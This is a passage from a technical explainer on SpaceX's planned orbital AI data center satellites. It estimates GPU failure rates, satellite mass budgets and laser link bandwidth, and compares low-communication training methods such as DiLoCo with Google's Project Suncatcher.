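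Lee's objection is much stronger for training. One satellite training a model alone at 600 km would have an uncorrectable error about every five hours. If each checkpoint took one minute to save, saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would take about 8 percent of the satellite's time, and restarts would take another 3 percent. Ten satellites training together would have an error about every half hour, and if every error stopped the whole group, they would lose more than half of their time. The group would need much faster recovery, or a training method that lets the other satellites continue when one has an error.

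### How many GPUs would survive five years?

Restarting can't fix a GPU that has failed permanently. In its prospectus, SpaceX warned investors of "permanent capacity loss", a risk that data center operators on the ground can mostly avoid by sending a technician with a spare part.

Meta's record from training its Llama 3 language model is an older but detailed guide to failures in data centers on the ground. Meta used 16,384 H100 GPUs and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which is about one every four hours. Engadget cites hardware failures as often as every three hours, but that figure matches the rate for interruptions of all kinds. Faulty GPUs caused 30 percent of all interruptions, and their high-bandwidth memory caused 17 percent. Other causes included software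 bugs and network faults. Meta still kept the training running productively more than 90 percent of the time.

If every GPU problem in Meta's record had been permanent, about 10 percent of the GPUs would have failed per year. Restarts cleared many of these problems, so the permanent failure rate was probably well below that.

Newer data suggest that memory is becoming a larger part of the problem. In 2025, researchers reported on two and a half years of errors in Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs. H100s had 3.2 times as many memory errors per GPU as A100s, the previous model, over the same length of time, although their other critical hardware was more reliable. A Rubin GPU has at least three times as much memory as an H100. The researchers estimated that a large system needs about 5 percent extra GPUs to cover failures.

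Nobody knows the yearly failure rate for Rubin GPUs in orbit, so the table below shows four possible rates. If a fraction r fails each year, 72 × (1 − r)⁵ of a rack's 72 GPUs should still work after five years. Operators on the ground sometimes use only 64 of the 72 and keep eight as spares, so the last two columns give the time until the spares run out.

| GPUs failing per year | Average time to first failure | Working after five years | Down to 64, if only the failed GPU is lost | Down to 64, if its whole blade is lost |
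|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 months | 68 | 12 years | 2.9 years |
| 3% | 5 months | 62 | 3.9 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 3 months | 56 | 2.3 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 7 weeks | 43 | 1.1 years | 3 months |

AI1's useful life depends as much on isolating a failed GPU as on preventing the failure. On the ground, an operator can switch off a blade with one bad GPU until a technician replaces the GPU, but in orbit that would waste the blade's three good GPUs for the rest of the satellite's life. SpaceX will want a separate power cutoff for each GPU and software that can divide a model among however many GPUs remain.

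The parts that link the GPUs can also fail. If every GPU connects to all nine of Kyber Galaxy's switch blades, losing one blade would reduce each GPU's bandwidth by about a ninth. The published description includes no similar backup for the board that joins all the blades. This board has no cables to shake loose during launch, but a serious fault in it could split the rack into disconnected groups of GPUs or disable it entirely.

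Musk told Patel that he did not expect servicing to be an issue. He said GPUs that survive an early period of failures are quite reliable, and SpaceX can run them on the ground first to weed out the bad ones. This is standard engineering practice and should help a lot. Turyshev's failure model also begins with an early peak, followed by a steady rate of random failures and then a rise as parts wear out. But Turyshev warns that launch vibration can cause hidden damage to solder and connectors, which ground tests can't catch because they happen before launch. The damage appears only when the satellite starts work. Radiation and repeated heating and cooling add to later failures.

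### The H100 already in orbit

The most direct evidence so far comes from the H100 on Starcloud's first satellite, Starcloud-1. In December 2025, a month after launch, the company announced that the GPU had run Google's Gemma language model and trained a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. This showed that a commercial data center GPU could survive launch and do useful work in orbit.

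Starcloud's mission did not show how long an H100 lasts in orbit. The company does not appear to have published the GPU's uptime, error counts or present condition. Even if the GPU worked perfectly for a year, a sample of one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly failure risk above 95 percent. Starcloud also planned an orbit of about 350 km, where radiation is much weaker than at 600 km.

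### Repair the satellite or replace it?

Turyshev estimates how much maintenance an orbital data center would need if its owner repaired it. The design has ten active satellites of 100 kilowatts each, one in reserve, and about 200 replaceable computing modules. Each year it would need about 70 repairs for failed or worn-out parts and another 323 to 349 planned replacements to keep the hardware up to date. Robots would spend 560 to 700 hours a year on this work. These figures depend on assumed failure rates, since nobody has operated anything like this design. *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) gives a general account of the study.

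Turyshev's figure, scaled to AI1's average of 120 kilowatts, is about eight failed or worn-out parts a year, or 42 over five years. These would include power converters and storage as well as GPUs. Each one would use up a built-in spare or reduce what the satellite can do.

Some failures would disable a satellite completely. Turyshev sets a target rate for these failures of 1 to 3 percent of satellites a year, which would be 10,000 to 30,000 in a constellation of a million. Turyshev also recommends introducing new software to a few satellites at a time and using parts from different production batches, so that one defect doesn't disable many satellites. SpaceX's tight schedule makes this harder, because slow-developing defects may not appear until mass deployment has begun.

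SpaceX will probably replace its satellites rather than repair them, as many observers expect, according to Engadget. Old chips lose much of their value even if they keep working. If performance per watt improved by 35 percent a year, a satellite with no failures would average about 52 percent of the computing power of one with always-new chips over five years. Losing 5 percent of its GPUs a year would lower that average to about 47 percent. On these assumptions, aging reduces the satellite's relative computing power much more than failures do.

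The usual argument against replacing whole satellites is their weight. Turyshev calculates that replacing a five-ton, 100-kilowatt satellite every four years means launching 12.5 tons a year per megawatt, ten times as much as replacing only its computing modules. AI1 is supposed to be far lighter for its power, at 70 kilowatts per ton by SpaceX's figure. Replacing every AI1 satellite after five years would then take 3 to 4 tons a year per megawatt, compared with about 6.6 tons for all the parts and supplies in Turyshev's repairable design. If SpaceX can build AI1 to that weight, replacing whole satellites could mean launching less than repairing them would.

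## Do the cooling and shielding fit the satellite's stated mass?

Most remedies for heat, radiation and failed chips make a satellite heavier. Halving the distance between AI1's radiator tubes would cool the warmest chips by 3 or 4 degrees but add about 150 kg of aluminum and ammonia. Thickening an aluminum shield around the computer from 10 to 20 mm would add 110 to 270 kg, and eight spare GPUs would add perhaps 50 to 70 kg. Each remedy may be acceptable by itself, but together they could make AI1 much heavier than SpaceX intends, and more expensive to launch.

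### What 70 kilowatts per ton means

SpaceX gives AI1's mass only as a ratio, listing a "vehicle efficiency" of 70 kilowatts per ton on its Starmind page, or 14.3 kg per kilowatt if a ton is 1,000 kg. The page does not specify whether this uses average or peak power. The satellite would be 1.7 tons at the average of 120 kilowatts, or 2.1 tons at the peak of 150 kilowatts. The peak is more likely because it gives the more flattering ratio and matches the output of the June solar array. The word "vehicle" suggests the mass of the whole satellite, though SpaceX may have left out propellant.

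Either figure would be a big advance on Starlink. Forethought puts a Starlink V3 satellite's solar power at about 50 kilowatts, and the satellite weighs about two tons. AI1 would have three times the solar power at a similar mass, while also carrying a rack of GPUs and a large radiator.

Removing Starlink's large antennas would save mass. *SpaceX AI Constellation* (ORAC, 2026), a post on a pilots' forum, cites an outside estimate that antennas and the mechanisms that point them at Earth make up about 35 percent of a Starlink satellite's dry mass. For a two-ton satellite, the saving would be up to 700 kg, which might cover AI1's computer but not its larger solar array and radiator as well.

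SpaceX's long-term goal is even more demanding. Basenor's *SpaceX AI Sat Mini* describes a plan to launch a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton. To reach that ratio, AI1 would have to be 30 percent lighter than stated, with the same power.

### Two studies that expect a heavier satellite

Turyshev estimates that an orbital data center needs 29.4 kg of solar panels and radiator per kilowatt of computing, which is twice AI1's total mass per kilowatt. Structure, propulsion, computer packaging and other equipment bring the estimate to between 34 and 59 kg. At those ratios, a 120-kilowatt satellite would weigh 4 to 7 tons.

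The solar array accounts for 16.9 of the 29.4 kg. Turyshev assumes that it produces 100 watts per kilogram, so a new array that only had to power the chips would weigh 10 kg per kilowatt. The satellite's other equipment adds 25 percent to the power needed, and electrical losses, time in shadow and wear account for the remaining mass. For 120 kilowatts of chips, Turyshev would install about 203 kilowatts of panels, compared with 150 kilowatts in AI1's first design.

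The radiator accounts for the other 12.5 kg. Turyshev allows 5 kg per square meter of emitting surface, including structure and protection against punctures. A panel that emits from both faces would weigh 10 kg per square meter, so AI1's 110-square-meter radiator would weigh 1.1 tons. Turyshev's estimate includes no batteries because the example satellite never has to run its computers in the dark.

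SpaceX would have to beat Turyshev's assumptions for both the array and the radiator. Under those assumptions, the array alone would exceed the satellite's total of 14.3 kg per kilowatt, and the radiator would leave less than 2 kg per kilowatt for the computer and the rest of the spacecraft even if the array weighed nothing.

Forethought is much more optimistic about radiators, but its figures also imply a heavy satellite. The radiator weighs 5.7 kg per kilowatt in its conservative scenario, or 13 percent of the system's mass, and 2.8 kg per kilowatt in its median scenario, or 8 percent. The whole system would therefore weigh roughly 35 to 44 kg per kilowatt, or 4.2 to 5.3 tons at 120 kilowatts. Both studies are from May 2026, before SpaceX presented AI1, so they are based on general engineering assumptions rather than SpaceX's design.

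### A rough budget for AI1

Forethought expects radiators to shed about 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, so a radiator for 120 kilowatts would weigh 330 to 710 kg. At the International Space Station's 13 watts per kilogram, it would weigh about 9 tons. But the station's radiators run cold and weigh only about 13 kg per square meter, so a 110-square-meter panel built the same way would weigh 1.4 tons.

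AI1's panel would run hotter than Forethought's, so it could be smaller. Forethought's carbon-fiber panels would weigh 2.4 to 3.6 kg per square meter, including plumbing, so 110 square meters of them would weigh 260 to 400 kg. Forethought also infers a figure of about 90 watts per kilogram from carbon-composite radiators that NASA has tested on the ground. At that figure, AI1's radiator would weigh 1.3 tons.

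A simpler design is a sheet of aluminum one millimeter thick with tubes every 10 centimeters. It would weigh about 450 kg including its ammonia, or 710 kg if SpaceX thickened the tube walls from one millimeter to three for protection against debris.

Forethought calculates that Starlink V3's solar array produces 91 watts per kilogram. At that ratio, a 150-kilowatt array would weigh 1,650 kg, almost as much as the whole satellite if AI1 weighs 1.7 tons. Forethought's stripped-down design produces 189 watts per kilogram, so a 150-kilowatt array would weigh 790 kg. No array in the spacecraft survey Turyshev uses produces that much power per kilogram; they range from 30 to 165 watts.

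The array might need to be even heavier because solar cells degrade. Forethought expects inexpensive silicon cells to lose 8 percent of their output a year, which would reduce 150 kilowatts to 99 after five years. To still have 150 kilowatts by then, SpaceX would need to launch 228 kilowatts of panels, weighing 1.2 to 2.5 tons. It could instead accept the decline, since GPUs will also fail, reducing the power needed.

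NVIDIA is aiming to make its Kyber Galaxy computer a third as heavy as the ground version, according to GeekRadar. The original NVL72, the GB200, weighs about 1.36 tons, and a third of that is about 450 kg. The Rubin rack is probably heavier. If it weighed 1.8 tons, the orbital version would weigh 600 kg.

This reduction is essential because an unmodified GB200 rack would account for 64 to 80 percent of AI1's stated mass. A large reduction is plausible, since a rack in orbit doesn't need a heavy cabinet or trays that slide out for repairs. But NVIDIA's target is more ambitious than Forethought's most optimistic scenario, in which servers become 54 percent lighter.

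Aluminum 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so a shield around an enclosure with 10 square meters of surface would weigh 270 kg. Kyber Galaxy is smaller, at about half a cubic meter. It could fit in a box with roughly 4 square meters of surface, and the shield would weigh about 110 kg.

A shield twice as thick would cost about $200,000 to launch, which Forethought considers cheap compared with $9 million for the chips inside. But its figures imply that the shield would need 400 kg of metal, around a fifth of AI1's mass, so it could still be too heavy.

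The table uses these figures for the July design:

| Part | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| Radiator, 110 m², with coolant | 260 kg | 710 kg |
| Solar array, 150 kW when new | 790 kg | 1,650 kg |
| Computer | 450 kg | 600 kg |
| Shield, 10 mm of aluminum | 110 kg | 270 kg |
| Subtotal | 1,610 kg | 3,230 kg |
| Left over if AI1 weighs 1.7 tons | 100 kg | 1,520 kg too heavy |
| Left over if AI1 weighs 2.1 tons | 530 kg | 1,090 kg too heavy |

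The remaining mass has to cover the frame and hinges, thrusters and propellant, steering equipment, laser terminals, control electronics, wiring and batteries. Turyshev allows 335 to 1,480 kg for these on a 100-kilowatt satellite, excluding batteries and a safety margin. Even the light version of AI1 would therefore exceed 1.7 tons, but it could fit within 2.1 tons with about 200 kg to spare.

That is not enough for a battery that could run every chip through the longest eclipses. Such a battery would weigh 240 to 420 kg on Turyshev's assumptions. The mass target is therefore a reason to expect AI1 to slow or switch off most of its chips in Earth's shadow.

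SpaceX's ratio is possible only if the solar array, the radiator and the rack all weigh close to their lightest estimates. The heavy version would weigh about 3.6 tons with Turyshev's smallest allowance for everything else. It could still cool and shield its chips, but SpaceX would have to launch far more mass for the same computing power.

The August design makes the target easier to meet because the rack and its shield don't have to get heavier when the chips draw more power. At 70 kilowatts per ton, a satellite with 175 kilowatts of computing could weigh 2.5 tons. The same rack and shield, plus light versions of the larger radiator and array, would weigh about 2.05 tons. That leaves 450 kg for everything else, compared with 100 kg for the July design at its average power. SpaceX has not confirmed that this ratio of power to mass applies to the larger satellite.

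Jin estimates that Starship will carry up to 30 to 50 satellites per flight. Forethought expects a fully reusable Starship to lift 150 tons, which would allow 3 to 5 tons per satellite. If each satellite weighed the advertised 2.1 tons, the rocket could lift about 70. Jin's lower figure may mean that AI1 is heavier than advertised, or that folded satellites will fill the cargo bay before they reach the weight limit.

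### Designs that combine parts

AI1 collects sunlight with one set of panels and sheds heat with another, and each set needs its own structure. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) proposes combining the two. The proposed satellite has about 16,000 panels, each 1.7 meters square, with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and a one-kilowatt computer between them.

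Each panel contains a vapor chamber, in effect a flat heat pipe filled with water, which can spread heat up to about a meter. The satellite needs no pumps or hinges that carry coolant, and a puncture would disable one panel instead of a whole cooling loop. Because the heat travels only a short distance, the chips could run at about 40 °C. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolate from NVIDIA's Rubin that chips this cool could run about 9 percent faster than with ordinary liquid cooling.

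The complete satellite would provide 16 megawatts of computing and weigh about 150 tons, or 112 kilowatts per ton. The design saves mass on the solar cells, which use the radiator as their frame and weigh only 1.5 kg per kilowatt, and on the computers, which weigh 0.7 kg each. The computers are so light because the design assumes thin, custom-made chips, which would also save mass on a conventional satellite. The radiator is heavier per kilowatt than the one in the light version of AI1, at about 7 kg compared with 2.2.

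The design has several drawbacks:

- The radiator can emit from only one face, so it has to be as large as the solar array. A two-sided radiator at 45 °C would need only 41 percent of the array's area.
- Almost every part would be custom-made, so SpaceX could not use NVIDIA's rack.
- The satellite would be 2.2 km long, and its designers intend it only for inference.

The design's shielding also looks too thin. The front of each computer has 3 mm of polyethylene, which weighs about as much as 1 mm of aluminum. The satellite would orbit at 1,000 km, where even behind 2 mm of aluminum, memory like that in Google's test would take about seven months to reach the dose at which Google's began to behave irregularly. A thicker shield would add back some of the mass the design saves.

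Bargatin and colleagues combine cooling with shielding instead. Their data center is a vertical chain of small computers joined by cables, each computer drawing about 2 kilowatts. Gravity pulls the lower end down and the chain's orbital motion pulls the upper end outward, so the chain stays taut without a stiff frame. The water that cools the chips also flows through an aluminum housing around them, and together the water and metal form a radiation shield about 20 mm thick.

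Each 2-kilowatt unit is supposed to weigh 10 kg, which looks too light. That would be 200 kilowatts per ton, nearly three times AI1's ratio. The solar panels weigh about 2 kg and the radiator about 5 kg, leaving 3 kg for the computer, shield and everything else. A 20 mm layer of water weighs 20 kg per square meter, so 3 kg of water would cover a cube only 16 cm on a side, with nothing left for the chips. Dividing the computing among many small boxes also creates more surface to shield than one large box would.

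The chain would orbit at 1,600 km, where it would never enter Earth's shadow and so would need no battery for eclipses. But it would face more radiation there than in any orbit in SpaceX's license. Each unit could power only about one Rubin GPU, so the design could not use the compact 72-GPU rack. The chain would be several kilometers long, and debris could cut it. Three parallel cables reduce that risk, and an engine at each end could bring down the two halves if all three cables broke. If the engines failed too, the chain could take about 30 years to fall back to Earth, rather than the five years the FCC normally wants.

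SpaceX could use the water shield without the chain, but that would save little mass. Surrounding AI1's compact rack with 20 mm of water would take about 80 kg, while 10 mm of aluminum, which stops protons about equally well, would take 110 kg. The water tank's own mass would cancel some of the 30 kg saving.

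## Why does the distance between satellites slow AI work?

Training a large model would take many AI1 satellites, which would exchange data by laser. Distance slows this exchange because signals take longer to arrive and because a laser beam spreads as it travels, so the receiver catches less light and can read fewer bits per second. For training, the lower data rate is far more serious than the delay, though critics often call the whole problem latency.

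### Latency and bandwidth

Latency is the delay before data sent from one place arrives at another. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. The time to deliver a message depends on both:

delivery time = latency + amount of data ÷ bandwidth

Light takes 27 microseconds (millionths of a second) to cross 8 km of empty space. A Starlink laser carries up to 100 gigabits, or 12.5 gigabytes, per second. If two satellites 8 km apart use such a laser at full speed, sending a 1,000-byte message takes less than a tenth of a microsecond, so almost all of the wait is latency, the time the light spends travelling. Sending a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) takes 80 seconds, so the 27 microseconds make no practical difference.

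### How a data center joins its racks

Every GPU in a rack has a very fast connection to all the others. A Rubin GPU can exchange 3.6 TB a second with the rest of its rack. AI1 would keep these fast connections because it carries a complete rack, but its connections to other racks would be slower than those in a data center on the ground.

A large data center connects its racks through a Clos network, which has several layers of switches. Each rack connects to many switches in the lowest layer, and each of those connects to many in the layer above. Data travels up until it reaches a switch that leads to its destination, then back down. Van Berkel puts the longest path at four to six links, with a delay of about one microsecond per link.

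The network has enough parallel paths for half the racks to send data to the other half at the same time without blocking one another. Engineers measure this as bisection bandwidth, the data per second that can pass between the two halves of a network.

Satellites can't easily copy this arrangement. Each laser link needs a telescope at both ends, and a satellite has room for only a few. The simplest network is therefore a grid in which each satellite connects to its nearest neighbors. Data for a distant satellite has to pass through all the satellites in between, using some of their bandwidth.

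### All-reduce, the step that every machine waits for

In each training step, the machines process a batch of text, measured in tokens. To spread this work across many racks, engineers usually give each rack a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. Each rack then calculates gradients, numbers that show how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors.

The racks have to average their gradients before the next step, or their copies of the model would no longer match. Engineers call this all-reduce. If four racks calculate gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the same parameter, all four must end up with the average, 5. A model with a trillion parameters needs a trillion such averages in every step.

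One common method arranges the machines in a ring and divides the gradients into as many pieces as there are machines. Each machine passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After almost a full circuit, each machine holds the total for one piece, and a second circuit passes all the totals to every machine. Each machine sends nearly twice the size of the full set of gradients, however many machines take part. With a trillion gradients of two bytes each, each machine sends about 4 TB in every step.

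All-reduce takes a noticeable share of training time even on the ground. Van Berkel cites a model from the research institute IMEC in which communication takes 20 to 50 percent of the training time, depending on the GPU generation, for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Limited bandwidth accounts for nearly all of that. Latency is negligible in training but matters more in inference.

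Engineers can also divide a single calculation among several GPUs. Those GPUs have to exchange results repeatedly within each layer of the model, so they normally share a rack. On AI1 this traffic would stay inside the satellite.

### How far apart would the satellites be?

In March 2026, SpaceX gave the FCC a layout with 11,131 satellites in a single sun-synchronous plane at each of 22 heights near 725 km. An orbit at that height is about 44,600 km around, so evenly spaced satellites would be 4 km apart. A plane tilted 30 degrees would hold only 333 satellites, about 133 km apart.

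On 29 May, SpaceX told the FCC that this layout was "only representative" and supplied a new one. The new layout divides the sun-synchronous satellites at each height between two planes, which doubles the distance between neighbors. It also adds two groups below 600 km.

| Layout | Orbit | Satellites per plane | Average spacing | Delay at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sun-synchronous, near 725 km | 11,131 | 4 km | 13 microseconds |
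| May | Sun-synchronous, near 725 km | 5,565 | 8 km | 27 microseconds |
| May | Sun-synchronous, near 575 km | 4,999 | 8.7 km | 29 microseconds |
| March and May | Tilted 30 degrees, near 700 km | 333 | 133 km | 0.45 milliseconds |
| May | Tilted about 30 degrees, near 560 km | 333 | 131 km | 0.44 milliseconds |

The six altitude bands that GeekRadar lists in the FCC's grant match the May layout. The March layout had only four groups, all above 600 km. The May figures are maximums that add up to about 1.2 million satellites, more than the license allows, so SpaceX can't fill every plane. Satellites in a partly filled plane would be farther apart unless SpaceX grouped them.

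Neighboring satellites in the same orbital plane stay the same distance apart, so each can keep its laser pointed at the other. Satellites at different heights drift relative to each other because a higher orbit takes longer. The ten sun-synchronous heights below 600 km would be about 2 km apart, so the lower satellite would gain about 21 km on the higher one in each orbit and pass a new neighbor roughly every 40 minutes. A training network that linked different heights would have to keep breaking connections and making new ones.

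### Van Berkel's model

Van Berkel compares a one-gigawatt data center of 8,000 racks with 8,000 satellites, treating each satellite as equal to one rack. The satellites form either a flat grid of about 89 by 90 or a cube with 20 along each edge. Lasers link each satellite to its nearest neighbors, four in the flat grid and six in the cube. Extra links join opposite edges of the grid to shorten the longest paths. The satellites are a few hundred meters apart, much closer than SpaceX plans, and their lasers run at Starlink's 100 Gb/s.

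| | Racks on the ground | Flat grid of satellites | Cubic grid of satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one link | 800 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s |
| Links between the two halves | 288,000 | about 180 | 800 |
| Bisection bandwidth | 28,800 TB/s | 2.25 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| Latency of one link | 1 microsecond | 20 microseconds | 20 microseconds |
| Latency across the network | 4 microseconds | 1,800 microseconds | 600 microseconds |

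The cubic grid has 2,880 times less bisection bandwidth than the racks, mostly because 360 times fewer links join its two halves. Each laser is also eight times slower than a link on the ground.

Light crosses a few hundred meters in about one microsecond, so the satellites' equipment must account for most of the 20 microseconds assumed for each laser link. At SpaceX's spacing of 8 km, a link would take about 47 microseconds, and the longest path through the cube would take 1.4 milliseconds.

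For one training step, Van Berkel assumes a model with a trillion parameters, a batch of one million tokens and six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The 8,000 racks or satellites together perform 2 × 10²¹ useful operations a second, so the computing takes 3 milliseconds.

Van Berkel assumes the exchange requires 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB in total. On the ground, 12 TB can pass between the two halves of the network in 0.4 milliseconds. The cubic grid of satellites needs 1.2 seconds, 400 times as long as the computing takes, and the flat grid needs 5.3 seconds. Latency across the cube adds 0.6 milliseconds, so limited bandwidth causes about 2,000 times as much delay as latency.

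Van Berkel roughly estimates that training in orbit could cost more than 100 times as much as on the ground. Van Berkel also considers cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit "not credible" within two or three years and thinks even ten years is optimistic.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

The outcome depends heavily on the speed of the lasers and the size of the batch. Google has proposed laser links of about 10 terabits per second (Tb/s), 100 times as fast as Starlink's. Van Berkel also tests this speed, which cuts the cubic grid's exchange to 12 milliseconds. A larger batch helps because it gives the satellites more computing to do between exchanges without increasing the amount of data they exchange. The figures in the table apply if the satellites finish computing before they start the exchange.

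| Network | Tokens per batch | Computing | Exchange | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 1 million | 3 ms | 0.4 ms | 88% |
| Cubic grid, 100 Gb/s | 1 million | 3 ms | 1,200 ms | 0.25% |
| Cubic grid, 100 Gb/s | 16 million | 48 ms | 1,200 ms | 4% |
| Cubic grid, 10 Tb/s | 1 million | 3 ms | 12 ms | 20% |
| Cubic grid, 10 Tb/s | 16 million | 48 ms | 12 ms | 80% |

Batches of 16 million tokens are realistic, since Meta used them for most of the training of its largest Llama 3 model. But a designer can't enlarge the batch forever, because beyond a certain size the extra tokens hardly improve the averages.

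Many recent models also do less computing per parameter than van Berkel assumes. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses only about 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained it with batches of 67 million tokens. At van Berkel's speeds, computing one batch would take about 6 milliseconds, but the satellites would still have to synchronize all trillion parameters. Van Berkel's figure of 3 milliseconds is therefore more realistic than his small batch size suggests.

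The exchange times are minimums, because they count only the data crossing the middle of the network. Each satellite also has to send its own 4 TB through its lasers, which takes 53 seconds with six 100 Gb/s lasers, or about half a second with six 10 Tb/s lasers. A rack on the ground with the 72 links of 800 Gb/s that van Berkel assumes would also need about half a second.

Engineers on the ground avoid this bottleneck by dividing each copy of the model among several racks, so that each rack exchanges only its share of the gradients. If 16 satellites shared a copy and used 10 Tb/s lasers, the exchange would take about 33 milliseconds, compared with 48 milliseconds to compute a large batch. How orbit compares with the ground therefore depends mainly on the lasers. A satellite with today's lasers can exchange about a hundredth as much data as a rack, which agrees with van Berkel's rough estimate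 of the extra cost, but one with 10 Tb/s lasers could exchange about as much as a rack.

Latency would matter only after the lasers improved. In a cubic grid of satellites 131 km apart, a signal would take about 14 milliseconds to travel the longest path, slightly more than the 12 milliseconds that fast lasers would need to transmit the data.

The model's calculation leaves out several practical problems, most of which van Berkel lists:

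- Common all-reduce methods for grids send the data across the middle once for each dimension. In the cube, that would triple the exchange time.
- The satellites would have to aim 32,000 to 48,000 laser beams and keep them on target. The links between opposite edges would be the hardest, because they span the whole formation.
- A failed satellite leaves a hole in the grid. The others have to take over its work and route data around it.

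Failures could be as serious as slow links. The rough estimate given earlier for AI1 at 600 km was one uncorrectable memory error per satellite every five hours. At that rate, a group of 8,000 satellites would have an error about every two seconds, and each one could make the whole group wait.

Van Berkel finds that larger satellites would make the problem worse. If each satellite had eight times the computing power, 1,000 of them could replace the 8,000, but only a quarter as many links would join the two halves of the cube. A Clos network in orbit, with a layer of satellites that carry only switches, would provide more paths between the computing satellites, but it would require launching many satellites that do no computing.

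### Training methods that exchange data less often

Van Berkel writes that new ways of training could help but there are "no obvious alternatives to all-reduce". In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which uses all-reduce much less often. Each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for about 500 steps without contacting the others. The groups then average their changes and start again from the combined model. In the team's tests, eight groups matched the quality of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

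Streaming DiLoCo, published in January 2025, makes the exchange less disruptive. The groups share different parts of the model at different times, keep computing while the data travels, and shorten each number they send to four bits. The same year, another Google team tested DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion parameters and reported that it performed better relative to ordinary training as the models grew.

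Decoupled DiLoCo, a later version that Google DeepMind published in 2026, also handles failures. Each group sends its updates at its own pace, and the others continue if one stops. The team used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s, much slower than Starlink's lasers. The same year, a separate project trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over ordinary internet connections.

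DiLoCo would make a small group of AI1 satellites much more useful for training. Suppose eight of them train a trillion-parameter model with batches of 16 million tokens. At van Berkel's speeds, each step takes 48 seconds of computing. An ordinary all-reduce over 100 Gb/s lasers would add nearly five minutes to every step. With DiLoCo, if the satellites exchanged data only once every 500 steps, they would spend about 1 percent of their time exchanging data.

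Eight satellites would still need about 17 months to process 15 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a large model. Adding more would speed up the work, but the original DiLoCo tests found diminishing returns beyond about eight groups, and nobody has shown that the method works with thousands. Van Berkel is therefore right about a constellation of 8,000 satellites each acting as a separate group. But DiLoCo could work between a few large groups if the satellites within each group had fast links.

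### Why Google would fly its satellites close together

Google's Project Suncatcher is a design for such a group. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe 81 satellites within a 1 km radius, at an average height of 650 km. Neighboring satellites would be 100 to 200 meters apart and exchange about 10 Tb/s over each link.

Satellites can exchange data faster when they are closer together, because a receiver needs a certain amount of light to read each bit and a beam spreads as it travels. Even a well-focused beam from a telescope 10 cm wide covers a circle at least 95 meters in radius after 5,000 km. If the beam starts with 5 watts, a receiving telescope of the same size catches at most 1.6 millionths of a watt. Halving the distance concentrates the light on a quarter of the area, so the receiver catches four times as much light and can read four times as many bits per second.

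Google wants to connect satellites using the same equipment that sends data through optical fibers in data centers on the ground. It sends 24 slightly different colors of infrared light along one beam, each carrying 400 Gb/s, for a total of 9.6 Tb/s. The receiver needs about 0.24 milliwatts of light, 150 times what arrives after 5,000 km. Google estimates that satellites could be up to about 300 km apart and still receive enough light.

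Below about 5 km, satellites can also add bandwidth by using several beams at once. Each beam spreads so little that a smaller telescope is enough, so several telescopes can fit in the space of one. Four separate beams would fit at 1.25 km and 16 at 320 meters. In theory, 16 beams could carry more than 150 Tb/s.

So far, Google has sent 800 Gb/s in each direction over a short path on a laboratory bench, about a twelfth of what it wants from a single beam. Aiming the beam should be manageable. It must not drift more than about 5 millimeters at a distance of 5 km, and the team says commercial satellite lasers already point that accurately.

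With 10 Tb/s links, 81 satellites as powerful as van Berkel's would need about 4.7 seconds to compute a batch of 16 million tokens for a trillion-parameter model, and about one second to exchange the results. They could process 15 trillion tokens in roughly two months if nothing failed. At AI1's estimated error rate, the cluster would have an uncorrectable memory error about every four minutes. It would have to recover within seconds, or it would lose more time to failures than to communication.

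### What formation flying costs

Satellites that start out side by side drift apart if their orbits take different times. A satellite in a circular orbit 100 meters above another takes slightly longer to go around and falls almost a kilometer behind on every orbit. Google's design gives all 81 satellites orbits of the same length but slightly different shapes, so they all take the same time. Seen from the center of the cluster, each of the other satellites moves around a small ellipse once per orbit, and the group stays together without using its engines.

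Earth's equatorial bulge slowly distorts this pattern. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a small change to the cluster's shape would reduce the correction needed to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center. With an efficient electric thruster, a three-ton satellite 1 km from the center would need less than half a kilogram of propellant a year. SpaceX used a mass of three tons per satellite in debris calculations for the FCC in May, though its website implies 1.7 to 2.1 tons. Correcting for differences in air drag would take some additional propellant.

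The risk of collision is a bigger problem than propellant use. SpaceX's satellites made an average of about 40 maneuvers each in 2025. A satellite with neighbors 100 meters away can't dodge debris without considering them, so the cluster might have to move together. A satellite that lost control would endanger the rest, and van Berkel warns that debris from one collision could cause others.

AI1's wings span 70 to 75 meters, which would make Google's spacing tight. In a dawn-dusk orbit, the wings would lie almost in the same plane as the cluster, so two satellites 100 meters apart could have as little as 25 meters between their wingtips. Tripling the spacing to 300 meters would leave a safer gap of at least 225 meters and still allow links of well over 10 Tb/s between neighbors.

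SpaceX does not appear to be planning such clusters. Its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, filed with its January application, states that its satellites "do not conduct proximity operations", a term that covers deliberately flying near another spacecraft. But faster laser terminals could provide most of the improvement without a tight formation, because SpaceX's planned spacings of 8 to 133 km are all within the 300 km at which Google expects 9.6 Tb/s links to work.

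## What can one satellite do alone, and how would its answers reach the ground?

SpaceX plans to address the latency objection by keeping the most demanding data exchanges inside each satellite. AI1 carries a complete rack, so its 72 GPUs can run a model together and use a laser only when they have something to send. SpaceX plans to send only the results to the ground, through Starlink. This works for inference because most requests are independent, so satellites can answer different people's questions without exchanging data.

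### Why short wires matter

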